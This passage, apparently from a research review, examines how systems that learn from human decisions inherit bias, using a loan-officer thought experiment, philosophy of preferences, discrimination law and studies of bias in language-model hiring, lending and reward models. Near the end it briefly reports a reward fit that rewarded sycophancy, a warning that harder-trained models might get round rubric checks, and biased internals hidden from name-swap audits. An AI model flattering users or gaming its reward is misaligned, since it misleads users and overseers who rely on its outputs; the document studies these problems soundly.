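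They also checked for race. Among the quarter of calls with the highest scores, 50.0% involved at least one Black child with the mixed label, compared with 48.8% with the outcome label and 51.9% with the decision label. Among all calls the share was 40.5%. Mixing the labels changed little, but calls involving Black children were overrepresented in the top quarter under all three models, and the figures don't show how much of that was warranted. Substantiation and offers of services are also social workers' judgements. If social workers share the call workers' assumptions about which families are dangerous, the check will give a good result because of those shared assumptions, whether or not they are correct.

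### Which accounts of the 0.70 bar survive

Each of these methods needs a measured outcome or an assumption about the decider, and most need both. For the loan officer's decisions, the outcome is whether the borrower repays. Sentencing and content moderation mostly lack a measured outcome, so conclusions about them depend almost entirely on assumptions about the decider.

| Evidence | Accounts of the 0.70 bar that it can rule out | What it relies on |
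|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of borderline borrowers | That she knows better than the file. Prejudice, mistaken belief, instruction and commission all survive | Repayment records, and a single bar for each group |
| Colleagues who see similar applicants | Instruction and commission, if colleagues under the same rules and pay show no gap | Random allotment, and colleagues who respond to rules and pay as she does |
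| Wrong ranking within group R | Prejudice, instruction or commission as the whole story | Repayment records, and the assumption that she wants loans repaid |
| End of the commission | Commission, if the gap remains. The other three, if it closes | The assumption that nothing else changed for these loans |
| Accurate figures on group R | Mistaken belief, if the gap remains. The other three, if it closes | The assumption that she believes the figures and isn't acting for an audience |
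| Overrides of a score | That she knows better than the file, if her overrides do no better than the score predicted | Repayment records and a log of overrides |
| Equally informed officers without a stake | Commission, if they apply the same two bars | The assumption that they know as much as she does |
| Agreement among officers | A grudge or an error that is hers alone. Anything the officers share survives | The assumption that what they agree on is right, if a model is to learn from it |

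## Deciding which of the decision-maker's aims are legitimate

Suppose the bank knows its officer's rule exactly. Her bar c is 0.60, her prejudice τ raises it by 0.10 for group R, and her commission κ lowers it by 0.05. The bank still has to choose which of these numbers its new system should use. It needed what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption to infer her aims from her choices, and it needs another to decide which of those aims to serve.

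Money makes the choice clearer. If a repaid loan earns the bank £1,000 and a default loses it £1,500, a loan with a chance p of repayment earns on average

£1,000 × p − £1,500 × (1 − p)

which is zero at p = 0.60. At 0.70 it is £250, so the officer will give up almost £250 of expected profit to avoid lending to a member of group R. At 0.55 it is −£125, so she will cost the bank up to £125 to earn a commission. In both cases she is spending the bank's money. It seems natural to keep c, because it serves the bank, and to drop τ and κ, because they serve only her.

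### Why the obvious sorting fails

From the applicant's point of view, the bank's profit is also a private interest, and the bar of 0.60 is based only on that profit. Suppose a lender also counted the £500 that a borrower gains from a loan he repays. The gain from a good loan would then equal the £1,500 loss from a bad one, and the bar would fall to 0.50. If the lender also counted the £1,000 of harm that a default does to the borrower, the bar would rise to 0.625. A credit union might well count both the borrower's gain and his harm, because it belongs to the people it lends to. The officer's record can show that she uses a bar of 0.60, but not whether a lender should.

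The commission may reflect a legitimate aim, because the bank chose to pay it. Perhaps the bank wanted its officers to find customers, and the lower bar is an unwanted side effect. But perhaps it wanted to break into a new market and was willing to lose £125 on some early loans. In that case, a system that removed κ would defeat the bank's own policy.

Judges who stand for election raise the same difficulty. A judge who gives longer sentences as the vote approaches may only want to keep her job. But judicial elections presumably exist to give voters some influence over judges, so she could say she is answering to the public as the system intends. Her sentences would be the same either way. Whether she should respond to voters like this depends on what a judge's job is, and people who disagree about that won't settle it by measuring her sentencing more carefully.

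Even τ may reflect a real concern. If the average default in group R costs the bank £2,333 instead of £1,500, perhaps because more of those borrowers move abroad and the bank cannot recover its money, then a threshold of 0.70 maximises profit. A bank that suspected this could examine recovery costs directly. If it found that borrowers who emigrate cause the higher losses, it could ask every applicant for a guarantor in case of emigration, and apply the 0.60 threshold to the rest of group R.

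Lowry and Macpherson reason this way about medicine in their editorial on St George's. They accept that the two usual excuses, women's family commitments and overseas doctors' poor English, contain valid concerns, but object to how the profession dealt with them. Nearly half of the students entering medical school were women, so the health service needed to appoint them, and hospitals would do better to provide crèches, which would also help nurses. Rejecting people with foreign names is an inefficient way to exclude those who speak poor English, and a better language test would do it properly.

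A system that learned only from the panel's decisions could not have suggested a crèche, because the file recorded only admissions and rejections. It would have had to work out that the panel cared about staffing and then look for other ways to keep posts filled. Lowry and Macpherson also warn against accepting such explanations too readily because, they write, discrimination all too often has no explanation except tradition. Among overseas and British doctors who had all passed the same psychiatry examination, four times as many of the overseas doctors were still in a junior grade a few years later, a difference that poor English could not explain.

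### What her choices are worth as a guide

A system could avoid all this sorting by serving whatever her behaviour shows she wants, which economists call her revealed preferences. This approach is attractive because the evidence is available, the system can respond to new cases without waiting for instructions, and nobody has to judge other people's aims.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, doubts that revealed preferences have any authority over what a machine should do, for three reasons. People want things that harm them, out of ignorance, addiction or impatience. They have preferences about how others should live, and some wish others harm. They also adapt to hardship by wanting less.

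All three apply to the loan file. The officer may take a commission today on a loan that will lose her the job next year. Her τ is a preference about other people. Adaptation affects the applicants, whose behaviour the file also records. Members of group R who have heard of many refusals may ask for £2,000 when they need £10,000, or not apply at all. A system that treated the applications as a measure of what they wanted would infer that they didn't want much credit.

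Gabriel argues more broadly that no amount of data on what people do can establish what they ought to do, because in each case they may be mistaken. He accepts that there may still be good reasons to train machines to understand people's values and intuitions. But somebody has to decide whose behaviour to learn from and whose to leave out. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough. Asking the officer for instructions would not solve the problem either, because, as *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) points out, instructions and intentions can also be misinformed, irrational or unethical.

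Gabriel prefers principles based on people's beliefs about value. These principles can combine respect for what someone asks with limits on harming others. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that his definition of values is too vague to put into practice. Gabriel admits that his proposal leaves open who should choose the principles, and he looks for fair ways for people who disagree to choose them.

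### Counting everyone's preferences except the nasty ones

The economist John Harsanyi defended preferences more firmly than most. He was a utilitarian, meaning that he thought the right action is the one that does most for everyone's welfare. He measured a person's welfare by that person's own preferences, because he argued that what someone wants is the ultimate test of what is good for them. But he excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, on the grounds that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt another.

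The bank's system would then no longer serve the officer in particular. It would take into account the bank's profit, the applicant's need and the officer's income. Harsanyi's list does not exclude her wish for a commission, which is ordinary self-interest. However, the commission only moves money from the bank to her, so it would seldom change the decision. If τ is ill will, the system would ignore it.

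It is hard to know which aims to exclude. An officer might refuse members of group R because she hates them, or because she feels awkward with strangers and finds it easier to say no. Harsanyi's list covers hatred, but it's not clear that it covers awkwardness, which harms the applicant just as much. He admired an older distinction between legitimate and illegitimate interests but noted that its inventor gave no clear test for telling them apart. He thought a satisfactory theory of the difference would be a major advance, but he left that work for later.

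Stuart Russell acknowledges that malicious preferences are an unsolved problem for his proposal too. Counting the victims' preferences as well doesn't reliably solve it. Suppose, generously, that a system could put everybody's wants on one scale of pounds. A member of group R with p = 0.65 would gain £400 from a loan, the bank would gain £125 on average, and the officer would dislike the loan as much as losing £250. The total is £275 in favour, so he gets the loan. If three officers at the branch felt as she does, the total would be £225 against. The safeguard would therefore weaken as prejudice spread. A designer can prevent this by giving malice no weight, as Harsanyi did, but the reason for doing so has to come from something other than preferences.

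### Laundering preferences

The political philosopher Robert Goodin tried to find that reason in people's own preferences. His chapter *Laundering preferences* (Goodin, 2010; first published in 1986) concedes that some preferences are too perverse to deserve respect. The usual remedy is to give the victims rights, which block certain decisions whatever people want. Goodin calls this filtering the outputs. He would rather filter the inputs, so that perverse preferences never enter the calculation.

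The loan officer example shows why the bank's choice of filter matters. Suppose the bank forbids its system to refuse any member of group R whose chance of repayment is at least 0.60, but leaves τ among the aims the system pursues. The system will then pursue τ in other ways, such as by charging these applicants higher interest rates, offering them smaller loans or answering them more slowly. If the bank removes τ itself, the system has no reason to do any of this.

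Goodin offers several grounds for laundering that do not depend on an outsider's morality. People have preferences about their own preferences, so if an officer wishes she did not dislike group R, ignoring the dislike respects what she wants. People may also agree to stop meddling in one another's lives if everyone else does. The officer presumably doesn't want a doctor or head teacher to hold her background against her, and she could accept a general rule against it.

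These arguments work less well on somebody who is proud of her prejudice and secure enough not to need the bargain. An officer from a group that runs the hospital, the school and the bank loses something by agreeing and gains very little. Goodin could still exclude her dislike by supposing a fair bargain, in which she didn't know which group she would belong to, but the exclusion would then rest on the fairness of the bargain rather than on what she actually wants.

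Filters can also remove too much. In its discussion of laundering, *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) covers altruistic, moral and political preferences as well as antisocial ones. A rule that removed every preference about other people would remove τ, but also an officer's wish to give first-time borrowers a chance.

### What she would endorse on reflection

Another answer is to serve the aims the officer would keep if she knew the facts and thought carefully. This leaves her in charge of her own values while allowing for mistakes and lapses. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi gives the example of a man with pneumonia who asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it works better than medicine A. His actual preference is for B, but his informed preference, the one he would have with all the relevant information, is for A. A doctor who cares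 about him should go by the informed preference.

This answer works well for the mistaken colleague, because a system that followed her informed preferences would hold everyone to 0.60. It might also work for the prejudiced officer. Harsanyi describes how people come to resent a stranger whose looks or accent remind them of a bad teacher. Someone who traced her dislike to a cause like that might well drop it. He also discounts preferences people adopt because they seem fashionable, and an officer may have picked up her prejudice from colleagues in the same way.

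But she may not change. Her estimates of group R are accurate, so the facts will not prove her wrong, and Gabriel notes Hume's view that full information and good reasoning are compatible with any aim, including a cruel one. Some philosophers reply that truly rational people would not hold such aims, but Gabriel considers this too contested to build into an AI system. On reflection, the officer might also decide that she needs the commission and sees nothing wrong with adjusting the bar to earn it. The system would then serve τ and κ with her considered approval.

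Reflection is also hard to observe. Harsanyi says that informed preferences are theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly in behaviour. Some behaviour still gives a clue. He takes a drug addict's willingness to seek medical help as a sign that the addict really wants to stop, even while still taking the drug. Similarly, an officer who asked the bank to hide applicants' names from her would be giving good evidence that she disowned τ, which her approvals and refusals would not show.

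It may be a mistake to ask any of this about her. Respecting a person's considered wishes makes most sense when they are deciding about their own life, but she is deciding whether someone else gets a mortgage, using money that belongs to neither of them.

### The standards of the role

Loan applicants deal with the officer only because the bank appointed her. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) conclude from considerations of this kind that an AI system should follow the standards appropriate to its social role, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on those standards. They reject matching a person's preferences as the goal, partly because preferences come from reasons and values, and partly because standard decision theory does not address which preferences are acceptable.

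This describes approvals well. When the officer stamps a file, she is certifying that it meets the criteria for a good loan, not saying that she would like the applicant to have the money. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) summarises the view similarly for people who rate chatbots' answers, whose ratings are better understood as judgements of whether an answer meets certain criteria than as their own wishes. If so, τ and κ are errors in applying the criteria. The system would ignore both and use 0.60, or whatever figure the bank, its customers and the regulator settled on, unless they had agreed on a lower bar for commissioned loans.

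Past behaviour still has a modest role in deciding which aims are legitimate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that learning a reward from choices is unsuitable except in narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh their values against one another on a single scale. Lending is such a task, since a bar of 0.60 sets how heavily a default counts. Past decisions could therefore reveal the standard that officers have been using, though it would be an old one. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* criticises methods that collect evidence about people once and keep optimising for it as people change, and learning from ten-year-old loan files has the same defect.

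The standards of a role can be bad. The selectors at St George's were applying something close to a standard of their role as colleagues understood it, and no one had negotiated it with the applicants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would say that this is why the applicants must have a say. But a negotiation reflects who takes part and how much power they have. People the bank has never lent to may not take part, and those who do may share the officer's dislike of them. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, mainly object to the proposal because the procedure may end up endorsing unacceptable values if the parties bring them to the negotiation.

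### A floor that nobody negotiates

Kazeev and Phan would instead fix some requirements in advance. The system's objective is competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, and it must do this while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. If it cannot, it can refuse. Once these requirements are met, it may adapt to people's values wherever no outside evidence makes one side plainly right.

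They defend the floor by pointing out that common preferences often fall below it. In a large international survey, about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through personal connections was common. In the European Union, 68% agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. A hiring model that learned from past choices in such places would favour well-connected applicants and make the practice harder to end. By contrast, each part of the floor is judged by something other than popularity, with accuracy judged by the facts and competence by results.

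In the loan officer's case, the floor would leave c open to debate, since lenders may reasonably weigh defaults differently. It would rule out pretending that a commissioned loan at 0.57 meets a bar of 0.60, but it would allow an openly advertised scheme with a lower bar. It would also require correcting the mistaken colleague's false figures.

It has more trouble with the prejudiced officer, whose estimates are accurate. If her bank published its policy of requiring 0.70 from group R, in a country where this was legal, nobody would be lying. The policy would fail on competence if the goal is profit, but Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal decide how to measure results, and this bank's owners might prefer fewer customers from group R, even at lower profit. That leaves lawfulness, by which Kazeev and Phan mean rules that apply predictably and impersonally, whatever a particular statute contains.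 A published bar of 0.70 is predictable, but whether it is impersonal depends on whether a rule may take account of someone's group, which is the question to be answered.

Kazeev and Phan say that their commitments keep a system from endorsing caste segregation, and they would surely want the same result here. They concede that their choice of minimum commitments comes from a particular tradition, but argue that it is still better to base a system on things that can be checked than on a count of opinions. That argument is persuasive for accuracy, but equal treatment has no similar external measure and seems to need a commitment of its own.

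### Anti-discrimination law

Legislatures have often made that commitment. If group R is an ethnic group and the law protects ethnicity, the system must drop τ, whatever the officer, her bank or her customers want. The law can also be applied without settling her motives, which is a difficulty for every attempt to infer her aims. The Commission for Racial Equality did not have to establish whether the panel members disliked the applicants or only misjudged them to find that St George's had broken the law. A court could treat the prejudiced officer, the mistaken colleague and the officer under instruction in much the same way, because all three hold group R to 0.70.

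The law restricts commissions less, but it can still apply to them. Suppose 80% of applications from outside group R carry a commission and only 20% of those from group R do. Even without prejudice, the average bar would be 0.56 outside the group and 0.59 within it. Lawyers might challenge the commission scheme for its disparate impact, and the bank would have to justify it.

Whether a law covers a case depends on how it lists protected characteristics. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius distinguish closed systems, which protect only the characteristics on a fixed list, from open ones, where a court can consider others, and hybrids of the two. They give the example of Dutch insurers who charged drivers more if their flat number included a letter, such as 4A. If group R were people in such flats, a closed list would not protect them, though the officer would treat them just as badly. An open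 list could protect them, but lenders would be somewhat less certain about what the law forbids.

A company can also evade the law by discriminating through a proxy. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a company that finds that 90% of people with a certain combination of car model, postcode and year of birth have dark skin, and then rejects everyone with that combination. A machine-learning system can easily find such combinations, and one that still had τ among its aims could find them without anybody asking it to.

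Laws can also be unjust, since a state may permit or even require discrimination. Kazeev and Phan say that their respect for predictable rules does not oblige a system to carry out every lawful request, and a system that declined to apply a discriminatory statute would need some standard other than the statute. In ordinary conditions, though, anti-discrimination law has a recognised procedure for making it, changing it and settling disputes about it, which the philosophical proposals lack.

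### Two applicants

The answers also differ in practice. The officer would refuse a loan to a member of group R with a 0.65 chance of repaying and no commission attached, but would lend to someone outside the group with a 0.57 chance and a commission. The table assumes that group R is legally protected.

| What the system serves | Group R, 0.65, no commission | Outside group R, 0.57, commission | Use of her past decisions |
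|---|---|---|---|
| Her revealed preferences | Refuse | Approve | They settle everything |
| Everyone's preferences, without malice | Approve, if her τ is malice | Approve, if the loan is worth more than £75 to him | They show how strongly she wants things |
| Her laundered preferences | Approve, if she disowns τ or would accept a rule against it | Approve, unless she disowns κ too | They supply the wants to launder |
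| What she would endorse on reflection | Depends on her | Depends on her | A starting point, which needs her second thoughts |
| The standards of her role | Approve | Refuse, unless the agreed standard has a lower bar for such loans | Evidence of the standard in use |
| A floor of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness | Approve, because the law requires equal treatment | Refuse, or approve under an openly lower bar | None in setting the floor |
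| Anti-discrimination law | Approve | Either, unless the commission scheme disadvantages a protected group | Evidence of a breach |

The £75 is the bank's expected loss on a loan at 0.57. Someone who counts everybody's preferences would compare it with what the loan is worth to the applicant, and might approve the loan whether or not it earned a commission. The bank would probably refuse it. We can't tell from the officer's record which of them is right, because she considered neither the £75 nor the applicant when she approved the loan.

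## Whether the findings carry over to AI systems that learn human values

The bank can set its officer's prejudice to zero in a new system because lending is a narrow task with a known aim. An ambitious value learner would have to sort good aims from bad ones across most of human behaviour, and would seldom have anything like repayment figures to help. The argument that it would fail in the same way as the admissions and lending systems goes like this:

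1. A value learner takes its evidence from what people choose, as the systems built from old decision files did.
2. The people choosing have faults that follow a pattern, such as a higher bar for one group, as well as random lapses.
3. Collecting more choices of the same kind does not remove a fault that follows a pattern.
4. Therefore a system that learns values only from choices will learn the faults too, unless someone supplies an assumption about which is which.

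The cases support some of these steps much better than others.

### Copying a choice and explaining it

Inverse reinforcement learning uses choices as its data, but the systems in the earlier cases copied decisions without modelling the people who made them. Neither Franglen's program at St George's nor GRADE represented what the selectors wanted or where they went wrong, so it is unsurprising that both reproduced the selectors' faults. A system given the fact that the mistaken loan officer underrates group R by 0.10 could correct for that before inferring her aims.

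This objection is right that the cases are evidence about imitation and reveal little about reward inference. The evidence on reward inference comes from theory and simulation. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a person's behaviour alone is not enough to determine both her aims and her errors, and Shah and colleagues' system learned almost nothing about aims when it started with no assumption about errors. Modelling the person who made the decisions therefore helps only if someone gets the model roughly right in advance.

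The objection also matters less for chatbots, because the usual way of training them on human preferences is a kind of imitation. Developers show people two answers to the same question and record which one they prefer. They train a reward model to predict these preferences, then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Each recorded preference is a decision label, so the reward model imitates the raters as GRADE imitated the admissions committee. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) points out that such labels record which answer someone preferred but not why.

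### Whether the faults follow a pattern

There is strong evidence that faults in human hiring decisions follow a pattern. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) takes its human benchmark from an analysis of 169 experiments in which researchers sent employers matched fictitious applications. Black applicants received 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified White applicants, and disabled applicants received 41% fewer than others. Random errors would have averaged out over so many applications.

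Less is known about the people who rate chatbots' answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reviews research on such labels and concludes that differences between raters often have structure. It raises the concern that a rater's state changes during the work and shifts her labels in a consistent direction. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines a dataset that developers used to train four reward models. When only one of two answers had a structured layout, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. This preference may be reasonable, since a good layout helps the reader, but the researchers warn that a reward model may turn a slight preference into a strong one, much as the bank's cut-off turned a 60% approval rate into 100%.

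Faults that differ from person to person might cancel out in a large enough pool. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) offers some support for this in hiring, citing an earlier field experiment in which discrimination varied a lot between firms. Suppose 20 of 100 employers call back group R ten percentage points less often than other applicants, and the other 80 treat everyone alike. A model trained on all their files, without a column for the employer, would learn a gap of two points. That is much smaller than the gap at the worst firms, but if all 100 employers bought the model, applicants would face it at all of them, including the 80 that used to be fair. A fault that most of the employers shared would shrink less.

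### More choices, and evidence of other kinds

The third premise is statistical. The loan officer approved 75% of applicants outside group R and 50% of those in it. With 1,000 applicants in each group, chance would typically move the measured gap by about two percentage points, and with 100,000 in each, by about 0.2 points. With the extra files, an engineer can measure the gap more precisely but still can't tell whether it should exist.

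But a value learner can also use evidence other than choices, such as how people explain themselves, argue, complain and apologise, and how their behaviour differs between work and home. If the officer tells a trainee that the bar is 0.60 for everybody and then applies 0.70 to group R, the contradiction is evidence about her values that her decisions alone would not provide. If she is dismayed to learn that most of the people she refused would have repaid, she was probably mistaken rather than prejudiced. This is the best reply to the argument, and it is why the conclusion covers only systems that learn solely from choices.

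Speech, reasons and regret also need interpreting, however. A system that believed the medical profession's usual reasons for turning away women and overseas doctors would have mistaken excuses for real reasons. Regret can mislead too, because a loan officer may regret a sensible loan that happened to default. Observing her in many settings helps only if her prejudice doesn't affect her behaviour in some of them. To use this evidence, a system has to assume that the errors in what people say differ from the errors in what they do. This is a weaker assumption than that people have accurate beliefs or plan almost perfectly, and it is often reasonable.

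Court judgments are a useful test because judges write down their reasons. Srivastava, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *IBPS*, collected 150,430 bail judgments from five Indian High Courts and trained Microsoft's phi-4, a language model, to predict whether the court granted bail and to write a justification. In the judgments, courts granted bail to 84.1% of applicants aged 65 or over and to 67.7% of those aged 18 to 30. Some of that difference may be proper, since a court can reasonably consider an old person's health. If some of it came from a dislike of young men, no judge would have written that down, and the model would have learned to give acceptable reasons for the same refusals. Srivastava and colleagues report strong accuracy and good explanations, but a prejudice that the judges shared would not lower either score.

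### Finding a fault without an answer key

Auditors found bias in the earlier cases because they had a standard to check against. The law barred St George's from marking applicants down for their sex or race, and a bank can look up which borrowers repaid their loans. There is no agreed standard for human values as a whole, so one could doubt whether it makes sense to call a learned value biased.

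Without a standard, faults are harder to notice, but that is no reason to think they are absent. If the panel at St George's had worked in a country without discrimination law, Franglen's program would still have copied its decisions. A partial check is also possible without a standard. Joe Collier entered the same applicant twice with a different sex and race. His test relied only on the premise that this should make no difference, so he did not need to know who deserved an interview.

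This check can find only faults that someone thinks to look for. For example, local public defenders had not noticed the effect of grooming on bail decisions before Ludwig and Mullainathan's study. If a society had never questioned some prejudice, nobody would think to change the corresponding entry.

### What language models do with job applicants

Language models come closest to being value learners with access to people's speech and reasons. Developers first train a base model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which includes people's arguments, confessions and complaints as well as accounts of what they did. In post-training, developers use example answers and ratings to adjust the model towards the conduct they want, which usually includes avoiding discrimination in hiring.

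*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025) summarises a test by An and colleagues of five models from 2023 and 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3-70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The researchers created about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned work experience, education and skills, and with names that suggested the applicant's sex and race. Each model scored the résumés from 0 to 100. All five gave women higher scores than men with the same qualifications, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men.

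For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Black women scored 0.38 points above white men, white women 0.22 above and Black men 0.30 below. These gaps are small, but they matter near a cut-off. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, a Black woman's chance of advancing would rise by 1.7 percentage points and a Black man's would fall by 1.4.

Prejudice inherited from employers could explain the models' penalty for Black men, and perhaps their slight preference for women, since human employers in Wang and colleagues' benchmark responded to women 4% more often than men. The advantage for Black women over white men is harder to explain. An and colleagues suggest that text from the internet may overrepresent certain views, and that developers' feedback and debiasing may have overcorrected some faults and added others. They tested only finished models, so they couldn't separate these possible causes.

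Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a similar test on fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They gave each model a real job advert and an invented candidate and asked for a yes-or-no decision on a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, chose to interview candidates with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. The gap in a field experiment on large American employers was 1.6 points. None of the later models significantly favoured White-sounding names, and most favoured Black-sounding ones.

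| Study | Model | Women compared with men | Black compared with White applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | Scored 0.45 points higher | Men scored 0.30 points lower, women 0.16 higher |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo (May 2023) | 1.92 points fewer callbacks | 2.12 points fewer callbacks |
| Gao and colleagues | Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 5.80 points more callbacks | No significant gap |
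| Gao and colleagues | Llama 3.1-8B (July 2024) | Not among the reported figures | 3.01 points more callbacks |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026) | No significant gap | No significant gap |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 post-trained models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Olmo 3 | Chosen 13% more often | Chosen 9% more often |

The two studies reached opposite results on whether GPT-3.5 Turbo favours women or men. The model gave scores in one and yes-or-no answers in the other, and the studies used different résumés and possibly different versions of the model. If such details can change the direction of its bias, it is hard to say that the model has a settled attitude to women. Gao and colleagues attribute the change after 2023 to better post-training, which is plausible, but a single model from 2023 is weak evidence of a trend.

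### What post-training adds

Wang and colleagues could test the effect of post-training directly, because some developers publish both the base model and the post-trained version. They compared ten such pairs from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families on invented candidates for 177 occupations. Each résumé stated the candidate's sex, race and disability status. The base models showed small group differences. Post-training made the advantage for women and for Black candidates about five times as large, and the penalty for disabled candidates two and a half times as large.

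These increases are partly due to the models getting better at the task. The base models' choices were almost unrelated to the candidates' qualifications, so they could hardly have shown much prejudice either. Post-training also multiplied the weight on each qualification by 3.4 to 4.5. Relative to those weights, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew somewhat and the penalty for disabled candidates shrank.

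After post-training, the models still passed over disabled candidates 6% more often than others with the same record. Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the post-training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in their sample whose training data is fully public. In the safety data, conversations that argued for the equal standing of disabled people were 34% rarer than those that argued for gender equality and 40% rarer than those that argued for racial equality. The model may have learned each norm roughly in proportion to how often its examples repeated it, but three groups are too few to establish this.

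Bone and colleagues found another fault that post-training seems to introduce. They tested base and finished versions of ten open models, including Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. The finished models were 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants than the base models, and the shift appeared in eight of the ten. Using intermediate versions of Olmo 3, they traced the shift to the stage at which developers train the model on example answers. That stage also brought the largest improvement in choosing qualified applicants, so a developer could not simply skip it.

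The finished models also agreed with one another far more. The share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, and ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. Much of the agreement probably reflects qualifications, because weak applicants are rejected wherever they apply. But an older applicant can no longer count on some firms having a different prejudice or none.

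These results are evidence against the view that language models simply inherit human prejudice, because the finished models differ from human employers in both directions. The results better fit a looser version of the argument, since post-training also consists of human choices about which answers are good, and it seems to have introduced systematic faults of its own.

### Bias that researchers put in on purpose

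None of these studies could vary how prejudiced the human raters were, which is the subject of the theorem on bias inheritance. Gaebler and colleagues did so with Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model recommended one of two occupations for a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers then corrupted the preference labels by reversing, with probability *q*, each label that favoured the recommendation against the gender stereotype. At *q* = 0.5, half of those labels now favoured the stereotype.

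The researchers fitted an ordinary reward model to the corrupted labels, used it to pick the best answers, and trained the language model on those answers. As *q* rose, the trained model made more stereotyped recommendations, including about films, although the researchers had corrupted only the labels about jobs. This is bias inheritance as Rambachan and Roth describe it, but here the prejudice also spread to a second task.

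With a different kind of reward model, the share of stereotyped recommendations barely changed as *q* rose. Gaebler and colleagues started from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic published to set out how its Claude models should behave. They turned it into 329 separate questions about an answer, such as whether it overstates its certainty, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. One question asks whether the answer treats comparable people differently, but not which group benefits. The labels could therefore change how heavily the reward penalised unequal treatment, but they could not directly make it favour the stereotype.

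A restriction on what the reward could express limited the damage, and people had chosen it before seeing any labels. This restriction is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026), by three of the same researchers, reports a similar result for applications to a master's programme. Models trained on past evaluations could reproduce the evaluators' bias when they used general-purpose numerical summaries of the text. Using features defined by experts reduced that bias.

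Written norms were not enough by themselves, though. To set the initial weights, the researchers had each language model rank answers using the constitution as a guide. The constitution discourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, but the weights fitted to Gemma's rankings rewarded it. The weights for sycophancy were near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. The researchers could see and correct the wrong sign in Gemma's case because sycophancy had its own question. They could not have found a fault this way if none of the 329 questions covered it.

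Gaebler and colleagues injected the gender bias themselves, used fairly small models, and selected from a fixed set of answers instead of letting the model search for answers that score well. They acknowledge that a model trained harder might learn to get round the questions.

### Credit decisions, and bias that stays inside

Results for lending are less consistent. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) reports that several open-source models recommended loans to minority applicants less often, or on worse terms, than to other applicants with identical finances. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a White applicant, and found no gap in its approvals.

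They then examined the numbers that the model computes on the way to an answer. The average difference between the two groups in these numbers grew from layer to layer but had no visible effect on the decision. Adding this difference back in the middle of the model could flip nearly all the decisions they tested in one direction, but far fewer in the other. They multiplied the difference by up to 40 to do this, so it may have little influence in ordinary use. But they also made the model discriminate consistently by retraining fewer than 6,000 of its parameters. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) likewise found, in a hiring task, that internal signals differed between groups where decisions did not. An auditor who only swaps names could pass a model that a later adjustment would make biased.

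An applicant's writing style can also act as a proxy for her background. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had language models rewrite American consumer complaints about financial firms in 36 styles that varied with age, education, region and social class, and instructed them to keep the facts. Three systems then decided whether each complainant should get money: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev 1.13.0, a model that outputs probabilities instead of text. Complaints in older, college-educated and higher-status styles did slightly better, but no gap exceeded half a percentage point. Changes to the relevant facts affected the decisions at least 49 times as much as style did.

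Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. Priest measured the sources of this variation for Jev and found that little of it came from the writer's apparent background. So for these systems, inconsistency is a larger problem than prejudice. Some of the rewrites changed the facts, but the inconsistency remained among those that two independent checkers had passed.

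### When people follow the advice

Employers often say that a person makes the final decision. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how much protection that gives. In up to four scenarios each, 528 people read five résumés and chose three candidates to interview, sometimes with simulated recommendations that appeared to come from an AI system. The candidates were men whose names and club memberships suggested their race, and earlier raters had judged their work histories about equally good. The researchers based the moderate level of bias in the recommendations on three language models that rank documents: E5-mistral-7b-instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral.

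Without advice, or with even-handed advice, participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. When the advice favoured one group, they favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time, whether or not the advice matched common stereotypes. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against the stereotype.

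The 90% figure is probably an upper limit for real recruiters, because participants lost nothing by following the advice when the candidates were equally good. But a model's advice can influence professionals too. The screeners in Cowgill's field experiment agreed with the model far more often when they knew its recommendation.

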